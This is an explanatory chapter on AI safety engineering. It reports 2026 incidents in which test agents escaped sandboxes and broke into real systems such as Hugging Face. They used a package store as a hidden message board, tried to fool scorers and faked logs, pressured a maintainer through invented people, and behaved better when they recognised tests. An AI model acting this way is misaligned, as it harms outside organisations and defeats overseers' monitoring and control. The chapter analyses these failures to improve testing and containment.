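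Designers can get round this limit by choosing safeguards that do little damage when they act by mistake, such as the redesigned MCAS. A filter that wrongly blocks a chatbot's harmless answer usually wastes a minute of the user's time, so it can be worth adding even if the chatbot is already fairly safe. An automatic shutdown for an AI system that runs a power grid needs much stronger evidence to justify it, because a false alarm could black out a city.

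## AI models that reached real systems during tests in 2026

During tests of their hacking skills in 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into computers belonging to real organizations. The testers did not intend this, so these were accidents. The published investigations show what most of the safeguards did.

The testers had switched off some of the models' safeguards, because the filters that stop ordinary customers from hacking with a model would also stop testers from measuring how well it can hack. In most of these tests, the main protection was a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed so that the model could attack only practice targets.

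### From a missing file to Hugging Face

The most serious accident happened at OpenAI in July. The company was running ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks that each require a model to break into a program through one particular flaw. Tens of thousands of AI agents worked on the tasks in parallel, and OpenAI intended each to work alone and without internet access. Agents could get extra software from an internal package store, which OpenAI had set up partly to keep them from contacting outside websites.

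Hundreds of these agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' conduct for METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risk. Together the two reports give this sequence:

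- **12 May:** During training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package store asking other agents for it. More agents began to leave notes, and the store became a message board.
- **26 May:** Agents used the store to reach the internet. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed both the message board and some forbidden internet access.
- **26 June:** Agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the store.
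- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
- **4–5 July:** The agents' traffic crashed the store. Staff investigated, discovered the takeover and shut the store down.
- **6–7 July:** OpenAI brought a rebuilt store online with the known flaws blocked, then resumed testing.
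- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet by a new route and started a new message board.
- **10 July:** An agent found Hugging Face login credentials that someone had left exposed online, and posted them on the board.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems and copied private data and code. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked them out.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.
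- **19–20 July:** A new alert, about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, led staff to stop the test. Among the agents' files they found Hugging Face credentials, and they realized that OpenAI's agents were probably the intruders.
- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed its part in the accident.

About 1,200 agents used the July message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how to fool the scorer. The agents had already worked out how to generate the secret codes that prove a task is solved, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify cheats. OpenAI's scorer did neither, so an agent could have passed by submitting the code. If Wijk and colleagues are right, the agents attacked Hugging Face largely to get around a safeguard that did not exist,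 an interaction that a designer would have had trouble foreseeing.

The independent investigation by Wijk and colleagues had limits. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could cover and could redact non-public information. Their scope excluded the safeguards and the planned remedies. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

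### What each safeguard did

| Safeguard | Purpose | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse filters | Block hacking | Off by choice | OpenAI knew beforehand |
| Customer-product instructions | Tell agents to stay within bounds | Absent | OpenAI knew beforehand |
| Review by a second model | Check risky actions before they run | Absent | OpenAI knew beforehand |
| Safety training | Make agents respect limits | Failed | OpenAI, mostly afterwards |
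| Sandbox | Confine each agent to its own machine | Agents got out on 9 July | OpenAI, afterwards |
| Internet block | Keep agents offline | Agents went round it through the package store | An OpenAI team in May; in July, OpenAI afterwards |
| Separation of agents | Make each agent work alone | Agents communicated through the package store | OpenAI staff in May and June, though its significance escaped the leaders in charge of incident response |
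| Security alerts | Warn staff | Worked on 27 June, but staff let the test continue | On-call staff |
| Monitoring of agents' reasoning | Flag bad intentions early | Absent from these tests | OpenAI, afterwards |
| Hugging Face's defences | Keep intruders out | Agents got in, but Hugging Face detected them | Hugging Face |

Two shared causes account for five of the ten rows. OpenAI tested the models outside its customer products, which removed the first three safeguards together. The package store then gave agents a way around both the internet block and the separation between agents. The store was partly a safety measure, but it became part of the accident, as the zirconium plates did in the Fermi reactor.

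The alert on 27 June worked, and the staff understood roughly what was happening, but OpenAI does not explain why the staff let the test continue. Agents had been misusing the store for weeks without serious harm, so the staff may have come to accept the misuse as normal, a pattern called normalization of deviance. The published facts also fit a simple misjudgement by whoever was on call.

Hugging Face, the victim, detected the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI's next alert came six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out, and it was about something else. Luck also helped, because many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, so the attack was already fading when Hugging Face ended it. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process probably shut those agents down.

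OpenAI claims that its new monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI built the monitoring after studying this attack, and the security team would still have had to act on the alert.

Agents might also tamper with what a monitor reads. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. However, Wijk and colleagues found faked command results in about 7% of the transcripts they analysed, all apparently small trials. The two statements may refer to different logs.

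### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into real systems. An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, and neither company knew that they did until the review.

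The six runs made up three cases:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and got into a database of customer or business records. It did this in four runs. In all four it recognized that the company's systems were real, and carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
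- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The two affected organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed anything. The software library's own security system had removed the malicious package.

Anthropic also missed a case in its review, because it overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

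In July, Anthropic called the accidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had treated real systems as part of the exercise, which seemed an understandable mistake after Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation. By September, the company thought the models had also misbehaved. It identified biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

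Anthropic was optimistic in July but changed its mind after replaying parts of the transcripts. One reason for its optimism had been that the internal research model decided to stop, but in most replays that model kept attacking. When researchers edited the evidence to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model said more often that it might do harm, but it attacked about as much as before. Only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Opus 4.7 responded better, attacking much less often when hints suggested that nobody had authorized the attack.

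The September explanation adds to the July one. Anthropic still believes a properly sealed environment would have prevented all four accidents. But after that safeguard failed, the next one was the models' own restraint, which also failed.

Anthropic also tested whether its other safeguards would have caught the three main cases. The misuse filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three, and an automatic check on risky actions would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case. This is a common-cause failure of two seemingly separate safeguards, because the model's bad argument that everything was simulated both removed its own restraint and misled the monitor meant as a backup.

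### A test with the internet left on

On 28 July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, noticed unusual data leaving one of its tests. The AI agents in the test had been acting against real people and organizations since 25 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they did so in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5, and the other used GPT-5.6 Sol.

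AISI had switched off the misuse filters and deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, so these agents did not have to escape from anything to reach real systems. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real software project, then invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm, but it writes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

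AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it was too slow to reconsider this as models improved. The first of these actions came four days after OpenAI's public disclosure, which had already led Anthropic to stop its own hacking tests.

The institute later replayed the test in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often used faulty reasoning to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people, so its failure to understand its situation was not the whole problem. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

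The targets in a replay are simulated, so the model was right to conclude that they were, even when its reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence anyway. This seems right, since Mythos 5 had used the same excuse against a real maintainer. The same difficulty affects the better results from newer models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether those models improved through training or were more aware of being tested.

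### Separate defects or shared causes?

A techno-solutionist can point to a specific defect with a technical remedy in each accident. OpenAI's package store had unknown flaws, Irregular's tests had an open connection, and AISI's agents had more internet access than they needed. The safeguards in the companies' ordinary products might also have prevented the accidents. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its coding product cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%. If this reading is right, such accidents should become rare once testers fix the defects and add the missing safeguards.

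A systems-safety researcher can use the same accidents to argue that the layers failed for shared reasons, one of which was impossible tasks. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and the test's creators think that many of these cannot be solved in the intended way. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An impossible task strains every layer at once because it gives the agent a reason to ignore its instructions, probe the sandbox and deceive the scorer. AISI also found that some of its prompts had wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where the prompt did not imply this.

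Training was another shared cause. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around limits, and that they did so more often as training went on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model deliberately trained on 80 tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while the same model without that training behaved much better. Training models this way both weakens their restraint and makes them more likely to attack the sandbox.

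People also overruled safeguards that were working. OpenAI's staff did so on 27 June, and Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. If shared causes like these matter most, agents are likely to find ways round repaired barriers, new monitors to miss some cases that earlier layers missed, and staff to keep dismissing some alerts.

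OpenAI's repair in early July was nearly a test of the two readings. Staff had found the flaws, blocked them and erased the message board. Less than two days after the rebuilt store went online, agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw. They soon had a new message board too, and OpenAI points out that the research model had trained while the first one existed. The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's excuse is further evidence for shared causes. But the July repair was a quick patch to one service, so it is weaker evidence about stronger remedies, such as removing the package store, which OpenAI did later that month.

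The accident rates, however, suggest that testers can greatly reduce the risk. Models broke into real systems in six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review, or about one in 23,500. At AISI, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, nearly 5,000 times as often. The comparison is rough, because AISI counted less serious actions and Anthropic's runs covered many different models and tests. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain unless the choice of model and the design of the test greatly affect the risk.

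When agents share what they find, making each one much less likely to misbehave may not reduce the overall risk by as much. A 99% reduction in the 700 attackers at OpenAI would still leave seven, and a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials that the others used. But seven agents might never have found each other or organized an attack on that scale.

### What the testers changed

OpenAI concluded that every security goal needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls. It now runs risky code in stronger sandboxes behind two separate layers of network protection, and is extending its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing. It also now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, staff needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI also stopped all use of the research model behind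 most of the attack.

Anthropic admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It paused some of its riskier training, as well as hacking tests of unreleased models by outside testers. It built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now check that the sandbox is sealed and that the task has a solution, and must give the model explicit limits. They now tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", which was false in all four of Anthropic's cases.

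AISI is adding finer network controls and live monitoring, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in its hacking tests. In October the institute set a stricter goal. According to its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models "behave as expected".

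The 30-minute rule, the conditions for outside testers and the decision to shelve a model are not technical remedies, because they limit what people may do. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, an Axios report from September, describes researchers who doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar accidents as agents become more capable. The companies have paused some training and delayed some releases, but "neither is stopping", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

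### The evidence since then

In August, Anthropic searched its recent internal tests and found that models had exploited configuration errors in several sandboxes. None of these exploits led to a break-in outside the sandbox. This is how defence in depth should work, but it also shows that the kind of mistake behind the earlier accidents was not confined to one outside company.

Anthropic also tested newer models in a simulation of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about 80% of runs, while its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. This is an improvement if it carries over to the real internet, but with a 30% failure rate, the models' restraint would be a weak safeguard when a sandbox fails.

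Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, described further cases. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, and worked around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that these actions had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

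The October cases fit the second reading in one respect, since the models again worked around obstacles instead of stopping, and some did so in ordinary internal use. But they do not show that the summer's remedies failed, because a case that Anthropic published in October may have happened before the remedies were in place. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR counted 44 incidents across several developers. This count shows that the behaviour is not confined to one company, but not how often it happens or whether it is becoming rarer.

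To show whether the remedies work, testers would have to publish how many tests they have run since introducing the remedies, every attempt by a model to escape, and which layer, if any, stopped it. Readers could then see how often the new layers still fail together.

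## What testing can show about very small risks

Counting failures works well when failures are common. But a model that breaks out of its sandbox once in 100,000 runs will probably not do so in a thousand test runs, so its results will look the same as those of a model that never breaks out. A system can therefore be very safe without anyone being able to show it.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is:

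(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is high, a long run without failures is unlikely. Statisticians usually draw the line where such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3.

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 1%. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 clean trials don't rule out a rate just under 1%. The shuttle's 24 flights before the Challenger accident gave a bound of about one in eight.

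The rule also applies to hours of operation. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, the usual standard for an airliner's flight-control software, a tester needs three billion hours without a failure. That would take one machine about 340,000 years. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

### Software that has to work for a billion hours

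NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing could not establish failure rates as low as one in a billion per ten-hour flight. At that rate, it would take about 1.1 million years to see a single failure with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They thought the cost of these systems would rarely allow testing more than ten copies.

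Engineers had hoped to save time by recording how the failure rate fell as they removed bugs, then extending the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs from an earlier experiment. The rate could fall quickly at first, and one program went from failing on 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% after five more repairs. But each remaining bug caused failures less often than the last, so it took longer to find. If the trends continued, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

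Testing the parts of a redundant system separately is also risky. In another of their examples, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures, so a tester might conclude that the versions fail independently and calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after a clean record. If the tester starts with no information about the failure rate, the chance of s more clean hours after t clean hours is:

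t / (t + s).

A system that has run for a year without a failure therefore has only a 50% chance of running through the next year without one. For a 99% chance, it would need to have run for 99 years without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence from good engineering practice and from the structure of the system. They thought combining all this evidence would help, but not enough to demonstrate the reliability that the most critical software needs.

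Both papers show that nobody can demonstrate this level of reliability by testing in advance, not that software can't reach it, and even the limit on testing depends on the system. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. The amount of testing needed depends heavily on the target. If a reactor's emergency shutdown is allowed to fail one time in 10,000, about 30,000 tests without a failure are enough, and a simulator running one per minute could finish them in three weeks.

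### More evidence than one machine can provide

Running many copies at once is the simplest way to get more evidence. A fleet of 5,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would still need 200 years to reach three billion hours. A chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day completes three billion in a month, enough to bound a failure rate at one in a billion conversations. But the conversations have to differ, because 10,000 copies answering the same question provide little more evidence than one.

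The bound also depends on someone noticing the failures. If a monitor recognizes only half of them, the bound doubles. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search that followed break-ins by the company's models. An automatic first pass through 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. How much the transcripts with no detected problems show depends on how reliably both stages detected trouble. A public release also provides evidence only by exposing the public to the risk, so it is a poor way to learn about an accident that must not happen even once.

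Prior evidence can let a short test support a stronger conclusion. Suppose engineers have good reason to be 90% sure that a design has no serious fault, and think that with such a fault it would fail one time in 1,000. After 3,000 clean trials, their doubt should fall from 10% to about 0.6%, and their estimate of the chance of failure on the next trial to about one in 180,000. The rule of three alone would give a bound of one in 1,000. But the improvement comes from the engineers' initial confidence, and the trials can't show whether that confidence was justified.

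Near misses help because they are more common than accidents. If an accident requires two safeguards to fail, and each fails one time in 1,000, testing the whole system would take about three million clean runs, while testing each safeguard separately would take about 3,000 runs each. Separate testing works only if the hazards that testers stage for the second safeguard resemble those that get past the first, for the same reasons that made the product rule unreliable. Near misses also give no evidence about accidents that happen in ways nobody is monitoring.

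### From 275 million miles to 271 million

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in their report *Driving to Safety*. Crashes in the United States then killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show it was no worse than human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

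Waymo has now driven almost that far. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports the company's data for 271 million driverless miles in five US cities through June 2026. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse, and 82% fewer that caused any injury. The company says this amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes, which implies that its cars had about 185 and human drivers would have had about 1,025.

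The record is much less informative about deaths. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over that distance, so even a perfect record would be weak evidence of a large improvement. The human rate counts deaths regardless of fault, and by that measure Waymo's record is not perfect. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another vehicle died.

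The injury figures are good indirect evidence about deaths if serious crashes are about as likely to be fatal for Waymo as for human drivers. That assumption seems plausible for ordinary crashes, but it would be wrong if the software had a rare fault that caused unusually bad ones. All the cars run similar software, so a faulty update could affect hundreds of them on the same day, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately.

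Independent research supports Waymo's general claim. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Over 50 million miles, those rates amount to about 64 crashes instead of 203. Chance could easily change a count of 64 by a quarter, but it could not plausibly explain the whole gap.

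The gap in crash rates between Waymo's cars and human drivers varies by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports the institute's finding that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Someone who had seen only the Phoenix figure would have overestimated the gap in San Francisco, even though the cars were the same.

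### Why AI models are harder to test

A car company can add up its miles because the task and the software change fairly gradually, but even a billion good conversations with one AI model are mainly evidence about that model. To estimate how often training produces a model with a severe hidden flaw, a developer has to count each trained model as a single trial. If it had trained twenty models without such a flaw, it could rule out only rates above about 15%, and only if it would have noticed the flaw. Similarities between models make earlier ones more informative than this calculation assumes, but how much more is a matter of judgement.

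Tests also leave out some of what happens in real use. Suppose 1% of a model's tasks are of a kind its testers never thought of, and the model fails at one in 100 of those. It will fail once in 10,000 tasks overall, however many tests it passes. If the testers did think of a situation but it arises only once in a million uses, 100,000 random tests would have less than a 10% chance of including it. Testers can find more failures by looking for such cases deliberately, but this doesn't show how often users will meet them.

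A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Suppose it recognizes a share r of n tests and always behaves well in those. Only the others provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, so the bound rises from 3/n to:

3 / ((1 − r)n).

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000 if the model recognizes none of the tests, and 30 in 10,000 if it recognizes 90% of them. The effect is probably worse in practice, because the tests that matter most are often the easiest to recognize. A scenario where a model finds an unguarded password and a plan to shut it down looks more like a test than a request to fix a spreadsheet does.

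Testers usually measure how often a model recognizes a test by counting how often it says so. In 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits. By early 2026 Apollo Research, which tests AI models, had found no flagrant misalignment in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's published assessment. But the model so often said it was being tested that Apollo thought its results provided little evidence either way. In October, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the newer Claude models, which behaved better than Mythos 5 in its replayed test, also said more often that they were in a test.

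These counts are a weak measure because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, and a model that does mention a test may behave as it would have anyway. A better experiment is to suppress the internal activity that goes with recognizing a test and see whether behaviour changes. When Anthropic tried this with Sonnet 4.5, the model behaved somewhat worse, so at least some of its good behaviour depended on recognizing the test.

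### Safety cases

When no single test is enough, developers can combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They divide the main claim into smaller ones and support each with tests, operating records, analysis or, for some software, mathematical proof. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that these claims must be explicit, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. British regulators have required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people.

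A reviewer then has to judge how likely the argument is to be wrong. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, treat this doubt as part of the risk. Suppose an expert thinks that a system's chance of failure is at most y, but allows a chance x of being mistaken. In the worst case, the system is certain to fail if the expert is mistaken, so the overall chance of failure is:

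x + y − xy.

If an expert is 99% sure that a system's chance of failure is at most one in 10,000, the overall chance could still be as high as about 1%, nearly all of it from the expert's doubt. This figure is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes the system is certain to fail if the expert is wrong. If the system would fail only one time in 100 in that case, the overall chance is at most about one in 5,000. But a safety case can't support a claim of one in a million if there is a one-in-100 chance that its reasoning is wrong and nobody knows how likely failure would then be.

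Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains something close to a safety case. The third of its eight main claims about misalignment is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that Anthropic has not detected. Four arguments support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way Anthropic trained the models the report covers, and the results of its alignment tests. Each argument alone supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

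Several weak arguments can combine into a strong one, but, like safeguards, they add little if they all fail for the same reason. If a model behaved well whenever it recognized a test, this could undermine at least the evidence from alignment tests and from experience with earlier models, which testers assessed in similar ways. Anthropic lists this problem among the limitations of its argument, along with the possibility that capabilities or behaviour will change suddenly as models grow.

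Words such as "somewhat unlikely" are also hard for an outsider to check. Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators of OpenAI's July accident, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies don't make standardized claims that outsiders can cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to do well on them.

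### METR's review of Anthropic's claim

Anthropic has become less confident that the risk from misalignment is very low. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from Anthropic's deployed models "very low, but not fully negligible". A security blogger notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the company's August 2026 report raised the rating from "very low" to "low". The blogger adds that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers for chemical and biological risks. During that gap, an absence of alarms from the classifier would have been poor evidence of safety.

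*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training, and they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

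They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This is the most damaging criticism, because a method that would report a low risk either way provides no evidence. Suppose a reader thinks high and low risk are equally likely, and the method reports "low" every time the risk is low and 90% of the time when it is high. A report of "low" should then raise the reader's confidence that the risk is low from 50% to only about 53%.

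Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not check the underlying data. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

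METR's reviews of a different risk, that AI could speed up research dangerously, followed a similar pattern. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. METR had much more access to Anthropic's data for its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

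Arguing that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe requires an upper limit on what it can do, and tests have trouble providing one. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish one. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model's results fitted the existing trend. That judgement was reasonable for Mythos 5, but it does not extend to a more capable successor.

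## Proving a system safe or removing the hazard

Safeguards can fail, and tests can't rule out very rare failures. The strongest technical answer to both problems is to make the accident impossible. Engineers can try to prove mathematically that a system will never do a particular thing, or they can remove something the accident depends on, such as an explosive chemical or a network connection. Either method can give a guarantee that testing can't. But the guarantee covers only the accident the engineers had in mind, and a proof also holds only if they described the world correctly.

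### A proof about an insulin pump

Formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must and must not do. Suppose an AI system decides how much insulin a pump gives a patient, and engineers put a small program between the two to keep each dose between 0 and 5 units. When the AI system requests a dose x, the program applies these rules:

1. If x is greater than 5, give 5.
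2. If x is less than 0, give 0.
3. Otherwise, give x.

The specification is that every dose is at least 0 and at most 5. We can prove this by checking each rule. Rule 1 gives 5 and rule 2 gives 0, and both are within the limits. The program reaches rule 3 only when x is neither greater than 5 nor less than 0, so x is within the limits too. This argument covers every number, while a tester could try a million and still miss one that gives a bad dose.

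However, the AI system might send "not a number", a special value in the format most computers use to store decimals. It can result from dividing zero by zero. Any test of whether it is greater or less than another value comes out false, so it gets past rules 1 and 2, and rule 3 sends it to the pump. The proof is correct for ordinary numbers, but the computer's format also includes this special value. Engineers can easily fix this by making the program give nothing unless x is between 0 and 5, but only if someone thinks of the problem first.

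The specification may also be wrong. Five units could be too much for a small child, and nothing in the rules stops the AI system from ordering five units every minute.

### Compilers and servers with proofs

Formal verification has worked well for some complicated software. One example is CompCert, a compiler that translates code written in C into instructions for a processor. It comes with a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves like the original, provided the original avoids operations that C leaves undefined.

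In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers. They generated random programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. In three years they found more than 325 bugs, and every compiler sometimes produced wrong code without warning. No two unrelated compilers gave the same wrong answer, so their failures appeared more independent than those in Knight and Leveson's study.

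CompCert's wrong-code bugs were all in places the proof did not cover. Six were in the unverified part that first reads the program. Two more occurred because the description of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to some of the unverified code. By early 2011, Yang and colleagues had tested CompCert for about six years of processor time, and it was the only compiler whose latest version they could not get to produce wrong code.

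Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three verified systems that keep copies of data on several computers. They found 16:

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | It did not require each request to take effect exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program |
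| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disks | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |

Researchers searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules that the computers follow to keep their copies of data consistent. Even mature unverified systems of this kind have many such bugs.

Most of the 16 bugs came from wrong assumptions about neighbouring parts. For example, one system's proof assumed a network that never lost or repeated messages, but its developers had connected the system to a network that could do both. A single lost message could leave some users with out-of-date data indefinitely. The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because of a similar mismatch between its legs and its software.

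Proofs still made the remaining bugs easier to look for. The faulty connecting parts typically had only a few hundred lines of code, and a testing tool that Fonseca and colleagues built for them could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. The three systems were research prototypes, and nobody knows how many bugs the search missed, so the count is a poor guide to how reliable verified software is in general, though it is better evidence about where to look for bugs.

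### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want AI systems to come with guarantees of this kind. Their proposal has three components:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. It must include every possible effect that matters for safety, and where it is uncertain it should err on the side of caution.
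- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable. Ideally, society would decide how much risk to allow.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, or a reliable upper limit on the chance of failure, that other people can check.

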